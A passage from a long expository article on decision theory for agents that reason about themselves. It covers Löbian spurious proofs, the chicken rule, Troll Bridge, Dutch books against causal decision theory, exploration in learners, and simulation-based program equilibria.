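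The theorem follows from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, which states that a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency. Suppose PA proves □P → P, and add "not P" to its axioms. The enlarged system proves that PA does not prove P, which is equivalent to proving that PA together with "not P" is consistent. The enlarged system therefore proves its own consistency, so it is inconsistent, which means that PA proves P.

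Suppose instead that, for each bill, the program tests possible payoffs in a fixed order and records the first one for which it finds a proof. It then takes the bill with the higher recorded payoff. For the $5 bill it tests $5 first, and for the $10 bill it tests $0 first. Let F be "the program takes the $5" and T be "the program takes the $10".

1. PA proves F → payoff 5, directly from the code of the environment.
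2. PA can also prove that this proof exists. Since $5 is the first payoff the program tests for the $5 bill, PA proves that the program records $5 for it.
3. Suppose □F, that is, PA proves that the program takes the $5.
4. Then □(not T), because the program takes only one bill.
5. Then □(T → payoff 0), by explosion.
6. The program tests $0 first for the $10 bill, so it finds this proof and records $0.
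7. With $5 recorded for one bill and $0 for the other, the program takes the $5. So F is true.
8. Steps 3 to 7 use only reasoning that is available in PA, so PA proves □F → F.
9. By Löb's theorem, PA proves F.

Assuming that PA proves only truths, the program takes the $5. Its proof that taking the $10 leads to nothing is a spurious proof, one that exists only because PA can prove that the program does not take the $10. Since the program does not take the $10, the material conditional "if it takes the $10, it gets nothing" is true. PA proves this conditional, but the program is mistaken to base its decision on it.

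Benson-Tilsen points out that steps 2 and 6 require PA to prove the order of the search. If these steps were always available, the same argument would prove that the program takes the $10, and PA would be inconsistent. In this example, the argument for the $10 fails at the corresponding point. Given a proof of T, PA would have to prove that the program does not record $0 for the $10 bill. A proof that taking the $10 yields $0 would then make PA inconsistent, so to rule out such a proof, PA would have to prove its own consistency, which it cannot do.

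The program could avoid these problems by calculating what the environment would pay a different program, such as one that always takes the $10. Benson-Tilsen notes that this method evaluates every option correctly if the payoff depends only on the chooser's act. He sets it aside because he wants to understand agents that can recognise copies of themselves by deduction. Replacing the chooser with a new program leaves those copies unchanged, including the one the predictor uses in the textbook version of Newcomb's problem.

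### Blocking the spurious proof

Soares and Fallenstein's version avoids the five-and-ten problem by looking for the best outcome first. They credit the following argument to Benson-Tilsen. Suppose PA proved that the program does not return some act a. By explosion, PA would also prove that a leads to the best outcome on the list. The program would then return either a or an earlier act that also provably leads to the best outcome, and it cannot return a because PA has proved that it does not. So either the program gets the best outcome, or there is no act that PA proves it will not take, in which case all the proofs it finds are genuine. With the two bills, the program looks first for proofs of $10 and takes the $10.

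Benson-Tilsen shows that a recording program has no other safe order. He first proves that only two numbers matter for each act, its true payoff and the first payoff the program tests. If PA proves a false payoff for an act, it can combine this with its proof of the true payoff to show that the program does not take the act. PA can then prove every payoff for that act, so the program records whichever one it tests first.

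With the two bills, testing $6 first for the $10 bill would be enough, since a spurious proof would then make the $10 bill look better than the $5 bill. But suppose the smaller bill were worth $7 and the program tested $7 first for it. A proof that the program does not take the $10 would lead it to record $6 for the $10 bill and take the $7, so Löb's theorem would again give the wrong result. To be safe for any payoffs, the program has to start testing every act with a payoff at least as high as any that is possible, or with an imaginary infinite payoff.

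Vladimir Nesov proposed a more direct remedy. Before doing anything else, the program checks whether PA proves that it will not take some act, and if it finds such a proof, it takes that act immediately. This is called "playing chicken with the universe", or the chicken rule. If PA proves only truths, no such proof can exist, because the program would respond by taking the act, which would make a theorem false. The spurious proof therefore fails after step 4, where a proof that the program does not take the $10 would now make it take the $10. Starting with an infinite payoff works in the same way, since the program would then take any act that provably won't happen.

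Benson-Tilsen is dissatisfied with this remedy, although his own result suggests that something like it is unavoidable for this kind of program. The program seems to undermine its knowledge of itself, and it is unclear whether it would keep the rule if it could edit its own code. The rule also doesn't help the program that always returns Low, because that program's single instruction cannot include a threat.

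Another idea is to trust the shorter of two conflicting proofs, since spurious proofs tend to be longer because they go through the chooser's own code. Scott Garrabrant conjectured that proof lengths could identify at least some genuine counterfactuals. Sam Eisenstat refuted this in *a counterexample to an informal conjecture on proof length and logical counterfactuals*. In his example, act 1 yields 10 if PA is consistent and 0 otherwise, while act 2 yields 5. The program takes act 1 only if it finds a proof that act 1 yields 10.

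PA has a short proof, given below, that act 1 yields 0. If the program's search has a length limit, PA also has a proof that act 1 yields 10, which traces the program's run, shows that it takes act 2 and applies the principle of explosion. This proof must exceed the limit, or the program would have found it and taken act 1. The shorter proof therefore gives the outcome as 0, although PA is presumably consistent and act 1 would seem to yield 10. Another of Eisenstat's counterexamples refuted a revised conjecture in *Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals Revisited*.

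### Troll Bridge

Demski's *Troll Bridge* presents Eisenstat's result as a story. A chooser wants to cross a bridge, but a troll will blow it up if the chooser crosses for a dumb reason, such as unsound logic. In the simplest version, the troll checks only whether PA is consistent.

| Act | PA | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Cross | Consistent | 10 |
| Cross | Inconsistent | −10 |
| Stay | Either | 0 |

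The chooser looks for the highest payoff it can prove. It first tries to prove that crossing yields 10. If it finds a proof, it crosses. Otherwise it stays and gets a certain 0. Let C be "the chooser crosses" and B be "if the chooser crosses, the payoff is −10".

1. Suppose □B.
2. Suppose also that the chooser crosses.
3. By its code, it crosses only if PA proves that crossing pays 10.
4. PA then proves both that crossing pays 10 and that it pays −10, so it proves that the chooser does not cross.
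5. PA can also check the proof in step 3 and work out from the code that a chooser with such a proof crosses. So PA proves that the chooser crosses.
6. Steps 4 and 5 make PA inconsistent. The troll therefore blows up the bridge, and the payoff is −10.
7. So PA proves that if □B, then crossing leads to −10. This is □B → B.
8. By Löb's theorem, PA proves B.

The chooser proves that crossing would be a disaster, so it does not cross. Demski's derivation first supposes that the chooser crosses, then applies Löb's theorem inside that supposition. A reader objected that the theorem does not hold in general under a supposition. The derivation here avoids this problem by starting with □B, so that no supposition remains open at step 8.

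This chooser tests the best payoff first, so it already meets the requirements that solved the problem with the two bills. The proof that crossing leads to −10 is still valid, but it gives the chooser a conditional that looks wrong, because if PA is consistent, as nearly everyone believes, the bridge is safe.

### Whether staying put is a mistake

Demski objects to the chooser's reasoning, not to its decision to stay. A chooser that acts only on proof cannot cross a bridge whose safety depends on the consistency of its own logic, because it can never prove that its logic is consistent. But this chooser is certain that the bridge would explode if it crossed, when one would expect it to be unsure. It also seems to treat the consistency of arithmetic as something it could change by crossing.

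One reader replied that the reasoning sounds sane in plain words. If I cross, I must have proved that crossing is a good idea. I have then proved that my logic is consistent, which only an inconsistent logic can do, so the bridge blows up. This is the short proof in Eisenstat's example, and it is a good prediction, because an observer who knew the chooser's code and saw the chooser step onto the bridge should expect an explosion. Another reader accepted the conditional for the observer but denied that the chooser should use it to decide what to do.

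Demski illustrates the difference with chess. A player sees that putting her queen in danger would let her force checkmate in four moves. She reasons that only poor players endanger their queens and that a poor player would bungle the checkmate, so she expects to bungle it and rejects the winning move. In the discussion, Demski conceded that a foolish-looking move can be good evidence of further mistakes. He still thinks it is crazy to use this evidence if the move looks foolish only because of the mistakes it supposedly predicts.

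He compares the case to the smoking lesion. An inconsistent logic, like the lesion, would both incline the chooser toward an act and cause harm, and the chooser avoids the act because it would be evidence of that underlying cause. On his account, proof-based decision theory resembles evidential decision theory, since both add the act to what the chooser knows and see what follows.

The verdict also depends on what the chooser does when it finds no useful proof. If it crossed by default, it could cross without having proved anything, so step 3 would fail. Demski answers that the troll can also blow up the bridge when the chooser crosses by default. He expects the argument to work again, though he says he has not checked it in detail. The chooser would no longer seem to control arithmetic, but it would still reject crossing for a circular reason.

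Probabilistic reasoning helps with the related problem of determining when agents keep their properties over time. Löb's theorem had been a serious obstacle for agents that must prove their acts meet some standard, but Stuart Armstrong observed that it does not stop agents that reason probabilistically. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) studies this problem and sketches positive results for agents that maximise expected utility.

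*Troll Bridge* also has a probabilistic version. The chooser assigns probability 1 to whatever it can prove and 0 to whatever it can refute. It crosses if its probability of crossing is 0, stays if its probability of staying is 0, and otherwise takes the act with the higher expected payoff, staying if the two are tied. The first two conditions are a version of the chicken rule. In this version, the troll blows up the bridge only if the chooser crosses because its probability of crossing was 0.

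Suppose the chooser can prove that crossing leads to −10 but crosses anyway. Staying would have given it 0, so it did not cross for the expected payoff. It must have crossed because its probability of crossing was 0, and in that case the troll blows up the bridge. As before, if the chooser can prove that crossing leads to −10, then crossing does lead to −10. By Löb's theorem, the chooser can therefore prove that crossing leads to −10, so it stays.

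Here the decision itself looks wrong. If the chooser could treat the explosion as a risk with probability c, crossing would be worth 10(1 − c) − 10c, which is positive whenever c is below one half. Demski notes that the argument still works if the explosion costs only 0.000001. Crossing would then be worthwhile unless the explosion were more than 99.99999% likely, yet the chooser still refuses. He adds, without giving the proof, that a chooser based on a logical inductor might cross safely many times, then find the Löbian argument and never cross again.

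Judged by results, staying is a mistake in both versions. A program with the single instruction "cross" would collect 10 each time, because PA is consistent and the program has no chicken rule for the troll to punish. Someone who trusts arithmetic and knows about the troll should install that program. A chooser that may act only on proof cannot follow this advice, because it relies on the consistency of PA. Staying is the right act for such a chooser, but "if I crossed, the bridge would explode" is still a poor prediction of what would happen if it crossed. The same defense of staying does not apply to the probabilistic chooser, because it is allowed to take risks.

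Demski calls this a catch-22 because a chooser needs something like the chicken rule to avoid spurious proofs, but the rule leaves it open to Troll Bridge. He considers spurious proofs a much more common problem than trolls. He also raises the possibility that the problem is too hard to solve and that agents will have to remain vulnerable to this kind of argument. In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* (2021), he notes that a chooser whose beliefs follow logic only loosely may escape the proof by luck. He finds this unprincipled, because bringing the chooser's beliefs closer to logic would improve them but make its decisions much worse.

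## Conditioning on the choice and learning from repeated play

A program that doesn't require proof can do without counterfactuals. Evidential decision theory uses P(o | π) in place of P(π □→ o), which makes one-boxing worth $990,000 and two-boxing $11,000 in Newcomb's problem. The chooser only needs a credence in each outcome given each choice, and it can learn these from experience. It doesn't have to draw a graph, rank worlds by nearness or find the predictor's copy of the code. The triviality result doesn't undermine this approach, because evidential decision theory uses the conditional probability directly and doesn't need a sentence whose credence matches it.

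### A bookmaker's argument for conditioning

In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, Demski claims that he can make money from anyone whose counterfactual expectations differ from their conditional ones. His argument is a Dutch book, a series of bets that each look acceptable to the person taking them but together guarantee a loss.

Suppose a causal decision theorist facing Newcomb's problem has credence 0.5 in each option. She values one-boxing at $500,000 because she holds the contents of the box fixed, but her expected payoff conditional on one-boxing is $990,000.

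1. Shortly before the choice, a bookmaker offers her a contract for $200. If she takes one box, it pays a thousandth of the difference between her payoff and $500,000, so she receives $500 if the box is full and owes $500 if it is empty. If she takes both boxes, the contract is void.
2. She values the contract by her ordinary credences, as she would any other bet. It is worth 0.5 × (0.99 × 500 − 0.01 × 500) = $245, so she buys it.
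3. As she makes her choice, the bookmaker offers to buy the contract back for $100.
4. To evaluate one-boxing, she now gives a full box a probability of 0.5, which makes the contract worth nothing. If she takes both boxes, the contract is void. Selling is better in both cases.

She sells whichever option she chooses and loses $100. The bookmaker doesn't need to know what she will do or what is in the box, because the prices depend only on her own credences. *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) also describes two cases in which causal decision theorists voluntarily lose money. The first is a single choice with an expected loss, and the second extends it to a Dutch book over time.

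Demski's argument applies to any theory that uses counterfactuals, including those that suppose a different output of the decision procedure. Say the chooser already knows more about what she will choose than the predictor did. Her choice gives her no new evidence about the box, but supposing a different output would still change the forecast. Her conditional and counterfactual expectations therefore differ, and the bookmaker can exploit the difference.

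The chooser must have a credence above zero in the act the contract covers, because someone certain she will two-box knows that a contract on one-boxing is void and won't buy it. According to *Dutch-Booking CDT*, an earlier version of the argument, the loss is proportional to the probability of the act. If the chooser's credence in one-boxing were 0.01, her causal value for it would be $19,800, and a contract based on that figure would be worth only about $9.70.

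A causalist can therefore reply that people who follow the theory know what they will do. Demski answers that reasoners seldom know the result of a calculation before they finish it, and that a theory of rational choice should also give good advice to people who do not always follow it. The reply is also hard to apply to *Death in Damascus*, where anyone sure of going to one city will find that the other looks better.

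One reader raised the case of a chooser who one-boxes only when a random device overrides her decision. The contract then has value only when the device takes over, and she cannot sell it then. She sells only when it is already void, so the bookmaker has not cheated her. Demski accepts this, but says that causal decision theory would still advise her to sell when the device acts, and that this advice is bad.

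Others suggest that by the time she sells, she has learned which act she is considering. Demski replies that she observes nothing between the two offers and would sell no matter which act she was considering. Someone who knows they will want to sell at a loss whatever they learn should not buy. The argument also assumes that buying the contract does not change how likely she is to one-box. Demski suggests making the stakes very small, which works unless the two options are almost tied.

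A chooser who knows that the second offer is coming could avoid the loss by refusing the first, but she would then be turning down a contract that she values at $45 more than its price. Her valuations before and during the choice still conflict, although that is a milder fault than a guaranteed loss.

The conflict does not show which of the two expectations should change. Schwarz, in *A dutch book against CDT?*, mentions philosophers who think that people should treat their acts as evidentially independent of the past while they deliberate. P(full | one-box) would then equal P(full | two-box), so both theories would recommend two-boxing and the bookmaker would have no difference between the expectations to exploit. Demski concludes only that counterfactual and conditional expectations ought to agree. He doesn't want to calculate counterfactual expectations from conditional ones, because a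 chooser who does that fails in Troll Bridge.

### When the choice is only a symptom

P(o | π) is undefined if P(π) is zero, since calculating it means dividing by zero. Any chooser who works out in advance what they will do can therefore no longer evaluate the alternatives.

A very small probability can be just as damaging. Suppose a robot can go left, which is worth 5, or right, which is worth 10. There is one chance in 1,000 that a cosmic ray scrambles its processor, in which case it veers right and crashes, for a value of −100. The robot otherwise expects to go left, and has credence of only one in 10,000 that it will go right deliberately. Its expected utility given that it goes right is

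(0.0001 × 10 − 0.001 × 100) / 0.0011 = −90,

so it goes left. An intervention on the route would leave the probability of a cosmic ray at 0.001 and make going right worth about 9.9. The robot's low opinion of going right sustains itself, because the robot never goes right deliberately and so never collects evidence that would correct it.

The usual objection to evidential decision theory is the smoking lesion, where the choice is evidence of a harm that it does not cause. Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, use a parasite instead, since everyone now knows that smoking causes cancer. The parasite makes people ill and also attracts them to cats. Suppose you are holding a kitten, and petting it has a utility of 1 while the illness has a utility of −10. Half of all people have the parasite, and 80% of infected people and 20% of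 healthy people would pet the kitten. If you pet it, your probability of infection is 0.8 and your expected utility is 1 − 8 = −7. If you do not, your probability of infection is 0.2 and your expected utility is −2. Evidential decision theory therefore recommends not petting the kitten, although petting it cannot infect you. Causal decision theory keeps the probability at 0.5 for both choices and recommends petting, which has an expected utility of −4 against −5.

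Evidentialists often reply that people can observe their own inclinations. The parasite affects the choice by making cats attractive, and you can notice the attraction before you decide. Suppose noticing it raises your probability of infection to 0.8. Petting the kitten then provides no further evidence of infection, so petting is worth −7 and abstaining −8. Evidential decision theory therefore also recommends petting it. This reply works only for people who know their inclinations, and only if the parasite has no other way of affecting what they do.

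The same reasoning can lead an evidentialist to take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. If the predictor judged her character, and she knows her character at least as well as the predictor does, her choice gives her no new evidence about what is in the opaque box. If the predictor instead ran her program, its forecast depends on what the program returns. She doesn't know that until her own calculation finishes, so her choice is still evidence about what is in the box.

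Evidential blackmail, a case from Soares and Fallenstein, shows how someone can exploit an agent that treats what its choice indicates as something its choice causes. There is a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost the agent $150 million. An honest researcher who can predict the agent's choices finds out whether the scandal will happen, then asks for $100 million only if exactly one of these is true: the scandal will happen, or the agent will pay when asked. Once the demand arrives, paying is conclusive evidence that the scandal won't happen, and refusing is conclusive evidence that it will. An evidential agent prefers losing $100 million to losing $150 million, so it pays.

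| Policy | No scandal (99.6%) | Scandal (0.4%) | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay when asked | Demand, costs $100 million | No demand, costs $150 million | $100.2 million |
| Refuse when asked | No demand, costs nothing | Demand, costs $150 million | $0.6 million |

The payment does not affect the scandal, only whether the agent hears from the researcher. A researcher who knows that the agent pays can collect almost every time. An agent that conditions on its policy before any demand arrives does better, because its policy is not evidence about the scandal. Paying and refusing then carry the same 0.4% risk of scandal, and refusing costs $99.6 million less.

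### Conditioning on the next act or on everything planned

When a chooser acts repeatedly, there is more than one thing to condition on. Everitt and colleagues model an agent that takes an act, observes a result and then acts again, in a world with a hidden state s that may influence its acts as well as its observations. After a history h, the three theories they define use different credences in s:

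- **Action-evidential:** P(s | h, next act)
- **Policy-evidential:** P(s | h, all acts planned from now on)
- **Causal:** P(s | h)

Even for a given s, the policy-evidential agent also uses its plan as evidence about what it will observe next. Causal decision theory has only one version, because intervening on a future act provides no evidence about the present.

Policy-evidential and action-evidential agents choose differently in a longer version of the parasite story. You may meet a kitten later, and for a fee you can first see a doctor, who will test for the parasite and remove it. A policy-evidential agent supposes that it would not pet a kitten if it met one, treats this as evidence that it is healthy, and skips the doctor. An action-evidential agent doesn't have this evidence until it meets a kitten, so it sees the doctor.

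Both versions still update on past observations, so neither is updateless. In Newcomb's problem, both would rather not look into the opaque box before choosing, because they would take both boxes after looking. With the usual numbers, looking lowers the expected payoff from $990,000 to $11,000. A causal agent has a different weakness, which Everitt and colleagues illustrate with a contract that costs $300,000 and binds the signer to pay $2,000 for two-boxing. A causal agent would sign it before the prediction is made, to influence the prediction, while an evidential agent would one-box without it.

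Everitt and colleagues condition on a policy by keeping every future in which the agent's acts match it. Futures in which the kitten never appears match any policy about kittens, so this method uses the material conditional that caused trouble in the happy dance problem. They consider the worry that an agent could make rain seem less likely by planning to do something very improbable whenever it rained. They answer that the theory allows only plans the agent would still prefer when the time came, which rules out most plans of this kind.

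This also rules out a plan to dance, since someone who already has the money would rather not dance. But the method can still assign the wrong values. It values waiting for the money and not dancing at $166.66, as before, when the correct value is $500. A policy-evidential agent would therefore accept $200 to give up its chance of the money, while an action-evidential agent would refuse the offer if waiting was not itself evidence about the money.

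### Uncertainty about one's own output

Conditioning on what a deterministic program returns makes sense only if the chooser is unsure what it will return. Standard probability theory rules out this uncertainty because it assigns probability 1 to every mathematical truth, including the program's output. But real reasoners are unsure of many mathematical truths. For example, someone who has not calculated the millionth digit of π might reasonably assign a probability of 0.1 to each digit from 0 to 9.

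Logical induction is a theory of such credences. A logical inductor treats its credence in a mathematical sentence as the price of a ticket that pays $1 if the sentence is true. Simple programs trade these tickets, and the inductor sets prices so that none of them can make unlimited profits while risking a limited amount. The prices may be poor at first, but they improve as traders exploit lasting patterns. Because the inductor cannot fully predict its own future prices, it is usually uncertain which act will come out best, so it can condition on several.

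This standard of rationality allows small losses to Dutch books but not unlimited ones, so it suggests a weaker version of Demski's argument. If an act stays reasonably probable over many similar choices, a bookmaker could exploit a lasting gap between the agent's counterfactual and conditional expectations for it without limit, so the two expectations should converge. If the act becomes very rare, the total loss may stay small and the gap can persist. Estimates for rare acts are also the least reliable, because an agent that gets better at predicting itself has fewer chances to learn what the rejected acts lead to.

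### What exploration measures

Exploration means deliberately taking each option with a small probability, so that no option has probability zero and the chooser gets data to estimate each option's results. It can also correct the robot's low estimate for going right. If the robot also goes right at random on more than about 2% of its trips, the ordinary trips outweigh the crashes, and the estimate rises above 5.

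The estimates describe what happens when the agent explores, which can differ from what would happen if it usually made the same choice. Suppose a program plays Newcomb's problem many times and occasionally picks an option at random. The predictor forecasts the program's usual choice with 99% accuracy, and may or may not foresee the random ones.

| Usual choice | Predictor foresees exploration | Average from one box | Average from two boxes |
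|---|---|---|---|
| One box | No | $990,000 | $991,000 |
| Two boxes | No | $10,000 | $11,000 |
| Either | Yes | $990,000 | $11,000 |

If the predictor cannot foresee the exploration, two-boxing earns $1,000 more than one-boxing, whatever the program usually does. The data then give the causal value of each act, because an unpredictable random choice is a randomised experiment, which removes the link between the program's code and its act. A program that learns from such data will two-box even if it was built to condition on its acts. It would learn that one-boxing earns more only if it explored in a way the predictor could foresee, for instance with a random-number generator that the predictor also runs.

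An environment can also respond to exploration itself. In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, Demski considers a troll that blows up a bridge only when a learner crosses in order to explore. A learner that initially expects a safe crossing keeps crossing safely, while one that initially expects an explosion crosses only to explore, so the troll blows up the bridge each time and confirms its expectation. Demski also objects to forced exploration because an agent that explores everything will eventually press a button that destroys the world. He would have agents explore only when the information seems worth the risk, which leaves some options untested.

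A learner that explores over policies keeps to one policy for a while, lets others respond to it, and records its average payoff, rather than occasionally making an unusual choice. A program that one-boxes for long enough to be predictable will average $990,000, and one that two-boxes for that long will average $11,000. With transparent boxes, a learner that compares acts finds that taking both always earns $1,000 more, while a learner that compares policies can learn that a policy of leaving the $1,000 behind gets the other box filled. Comparing policies takes many more trials, because there are more policies than acts and each needs a long run. It also requires the predictor to respond to a temporary policy as it would to a permanent one.

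### What learners settle on when others respond to their policy

The difference between learning about acts and learning about policies matters outside Newcomb's problem. Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, give the example of self-driving cars that learn whether to drive carefully. If a car chooses its style at random each day, other drivers cannot tell which style it is using, and careful driving looks good because it reduces accidents. Once everyone knows that these cars always drive carefully, people cut in front of them, and journeys take longer.

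Bell and colleagues study value-based learners, which keep a running estimate of the reward from each act in each situation and increasingly favour the act with the highest estimate. They prove that if such a learner settles on a policy and its estimates become accurate, the policy must be ratifiable. A policy is ratifiable if every act it takes with positive probability is a best act given that the learner follows that policy.

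In their version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor knows the learner's probability p of one-boxing and fills the opaque box with probability p. One-boxing pays 10 if the box is full and 0 if it is empty, and two-boxing pays 15 or 5. The expected rewards are

- one-boxing: 10p
- two-boxing: 15p + 5(1 − p) = 10p + 5

Two-boxing earns 5 more than one-boxing for every p, so the only ratifiable policy is always to two-box, which earns 5. A policy's average reward is p × 10p + (1 − p)(10p + 5) = 5 + 5p. This is highest at p = 1, where the learner always one-boxes and earns 10. The learner accurately estimates the reward of each act under its current policy, but following those estimates leads it away from the best policy.

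Bell and colleagues' full result requires the learner to keep trying every act. If it stops exploring, its estimates have to be accurate only for the acts it continues to take. It could then settle on one-boxing because it never discovers that two-boxing pays more, and it would end up richer than if it had explored enough. Exploration can also fail to find the best of several ratifiable policies. For example, if two copies of a learner play Alice and Bob's button game, always pressing button 1 is ratifiable, because a copy that tries button 2 alone wins nothing.

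Some learners never settle on a policy. In *Death in Damascus*, with a reward of 10 for avoiding Death, the best policy and the only ratifiable one is to go to each city with probability one half, which earns 5 on average. A learner that nearly always picks the act with the higher estimated reward cannot follow this policy. Whenever it favours a city, Death is waiting there, so its estimate for that city falls until it switches to the other. The learner keeps switching, and its average reward approaches zero as its exploration fades.

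A softmax learner, which chooses better-looking acts more often but still randomises, can do better. Bell and colleagues tested one in a version where meeting Death in Aleppo still earns 5. The only ratifiable policy is to go to Aleppo two thirds of the time, and in their simulations the learner reliably found it if its choices became less random slowly enough. They also constructed a game of rock-paper-scissors in which a win earns 1, a loss subtracts 10, and the opponent copies the learner's probabilities. In this game, simulated softmax learners that nearly always took the best-looking act swung between acts for longer and longer periods. Bell and colleagues suspect that these swings never end, but have not proved it.

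### Refunding bets on the act not taken

Demski suggests how a learner could arrive at one-boxing. In his example, the small box holds $1, the big box holds $10 or nothing, and the predictor never makes a mistake. The learner's counterfactual expectations can come from either of two competing hypotheses. The causal hypothesis holds the contents fixed, so if the learner has a credence of 0.5 in each act, it predicts $5 from one-boxing and $6 from two-boxing. Under the other hypothesis, the forecast varies with the choice, so it predicts $10 from one-boxing and $1 from two-boxing.

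Suppose the learner takes one box and finds $10. If it also bets on what two-boxing would have paid, it has to settle that bet by its own beliefs, because nobody can observe the answer. If the causal hypothesis still dominates those beliefs, the learner values two-boxing at $11. The rival hypothesis then loses money for having predicted $1, even though it correctly predicted the payoff from one-boxing. Demski suspects that the causal hypothesis could dominate forever in this way. Sam Eisenstat once defended this as reasonable for a learner that thinks the predictor rewards one-boxing only when it is exploratory.

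If the learner refunds all bets on the act it did not take, only the prediction for the actual choice matters. The rival hypothesis is right whether the learner takes one box or two, while the causal hypothesis is wrong by $5 each time, so the learner comes to favour one-boxing. This works only while the learner is uncertain what it will do, because if it is sure to two-box, both hypotheses predict $1 and it learns nothing.

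Ordinary conditional credences behave like refunded bets, but they must also agree with proofs, and this requirement stops the chooser from crossing in Troll Bridge. Demski would like refunded bets whose prices can stay high despite a proof that the act leads to disaster. If the chooser's value for crossing stayed at 10, it could cross for a good reason even supposing such a proof exists, and Löb's theorem would no longer apply. He has not constructed such bets, and thinks they would probably still need the chicken rule.

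### Agents that predict their own acts

In a more recent approach, the agent's beliefs include the connection between itself and others from the start. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) describes agents that predict their own acts along with everything else. Each hypothesis is a "universe" that combines a policy for the agent with an environment that may contain other agents. To evaluate an act, the agent updates its credences over universes as if it had seen itself perform the act, then predicts what follows. Meulemans and colleagues prefer this action-evidential method to causal intervention partly because it makes cooperation possible, and partly because current AI prediction models estimate conditional probabilities and do not easily support interventions.

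Suppose such an agent plays the prisoner's dilemma once against a similar program, with the payoffs used earlier. It has credence 0.4 that both cooperate, 0.4 that both defect, and 0.1 in each of the mixed cases. Given that it cooperates, the other program cooperates with probability 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8. Given that it defects, the other program defects with the same probability. Cooperating is then worth 1.6 and defecting 1.4, the same values that functional decision theory gives against an opponent who mirrors the chooser 80% of the time. But this calculation uses only the agent's credences and the payoffs, so nobody has to decide which programs compute the same function.

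Meulemans and colleagues measure the connection between an agent's policy and its environment by how much information the policy carries about the environment. If it carries none, the agent behaves like an ordinary agent that treats itself as separate from the world. They prove that a prior favouring simple universes always contains some such connection, because two similar agents take less code to describe than two unrelated ones.

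Like the other conditional methods, this one needs every act to have positive probability. Meulemans and colleagues call this a "grain of uncertainty" and point out that including one hypothesis in which everything happens at random is enough. They also need a "grain of truth", meaning that the agent gives some initial credence to the universe it inhabits. This is hard to ensure because that universe contains the agent, whose behaviour depends on those credences. They achieve it by extending a device called a reflective oracle. With a grain of truth, the agent's predictions about what actually happens become accurate. In repeated games, such agents approach a state in which each follows the policy that is best by its own credences, and nothing they observe contradicts those credences.

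An agent can predict accurately what happens and still be wrong about the acts it rejects. Meulemans and colleagues explain that an ordinary Bayesian agent may believe any departure from its present policy would be a catastrophe, and never find out otherwise because it never deviates. Similarly, two copies that always cooperate never see what happens when one of them tries to defect, so their observations fit equally well with the evidential prediction that the other would defect too and the causal prediction that it would still cooperate. If each copy explored with its own independent random device, it would see the other cooperate while it defected, and the data would favour defection.

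## When another agent simulates the policy

In Newcomb's problem, only the predictor runs the other agent's program, so the simulation finishes before the chooser starts to deliberate. If two agents can read each other's code, each may try to forecast the other. The probability of an outcome under a policy then depends on how the other agent makes its forecast and on which agent adapts to the other.

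### Two programs that run each other

Suppose each player in the prisoner's dilemma is a program that runs the other and copies its act. Program A begins by running B, which begins by running A, and so on without end, so neither program ever returns an act. The probabilities of the four possible outcomes then add up to 0 instead of 1, and the expected-utility formula gives no value for choosing program A. Faster computers would not help, because the chain of runs is infinite.

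Game theorists study such cases as program games. Each player submits a program that receives the other program's source code and returns an act. Moshe Tennenholtz defined a program equilibrium as a set of programs such that no player could do better by submitting a different one. As before, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0.

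The simplest way to avoid the endless run is to compare the programs' code. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) describes IsMeBot, a program that cooperates only if the other program's code is identical to its own. Two copies earn 2 each, and a player who submitted anything else would earn at most 1, so the pair is a program equilibrium. But if someone adds a comment to one copy, the two programs defect against each other, even though the comment doesn't change how the code runs. Tennenholtz (2004) used such comparisons to prove that a program equilibrium can give the players any payoffs they could reach by independent strategies, provided that each gets at least the payoff the others could hold them down to, which is 1 in the prisoner's dilemma.

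Choosing which program to submit is an ordinary causal choice, because the other program reads the submission afterwards. Causal and functional decision theorists can therefore agree on that choice. They still disagree about whether a program that is already running should return "defect" just this once.

### Stopping at random

Caspar Oesterheld proposed a more robust repair in 2019, which Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, describe and extend. His program for the prisoner's dilemma works as follows:

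1. With probability ε, it cooperates without examining the opponent.
2. Otherwise, it runs the opponent against itself and copies the act that the opponent returns.

Two such programs may still run each other many levels deep, but each level has probability ε of being the last. If ε is 0.05, there are 20 runs on average. The innermost run cooperates, and every run above it copies that act, so both players cooperate and earn 2.

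If one player submits a program that always defects, Oesterheld's grounded program cooperates only in step 1, so P(defect □→ it cooperates) = ε. Defecting then earns 3ε + 1(1 − ε) = 1 + 2ε, which is less than the 2 from mutual cooperation when ε is below one half. If the player's program instead cooperates with probability q, the grounded program cooperates with probability ε + (1 − ε)q, and the player's expected payoff is 1 + 2ε + (1 − 2ε)q. For ε below one half, this is highest at q = 1. A smaller ε makes defection less attractive but takes more computation. At ε = 0.01, defecting earns only 1.02, but two grounded programs need 100 runs on average.

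The method depends only on what the opponent does, so a comment in its code makes no difference. It also works on opponents whose code is too opaque to analyse, such as large neural networks.

This simulation method does not extend easily to three players. If each program simulates both of the others, every run starts 2 − 2ε new runs on average. When ε is below one half, that average is more than one, so the runs can multiply forever. A program could instead simulate just one of the other players, picked at random. Cooper and colleagues give a game where this fails because a player needs to know whom to punish. The simulated player may be defecting only to punish the third player, and a single simulation does not show who defected first.

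Cooper and colleagues give all the programs access to one sequence of random numbers. Each program counts how many numbers come before the first one below ε. If the count is zero, it acts immediately. Otherwise, it runs all the programs with some numbers removed from the front of the sequence, which gives those runs a lower count. Every simulation therefore ends, and each program can respond to a history of simulated acts, as if the players had met repeatedly. Cooper and colleagues prove that such programs can sustain any feasible payoffs that give each player strictly more than the minimum the others could impose. They also prove that without a shared random sequence, programs based on simulation cannot sustain all the payoffs that Tennenholtz's theorem allows.

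### Cooperation by proof

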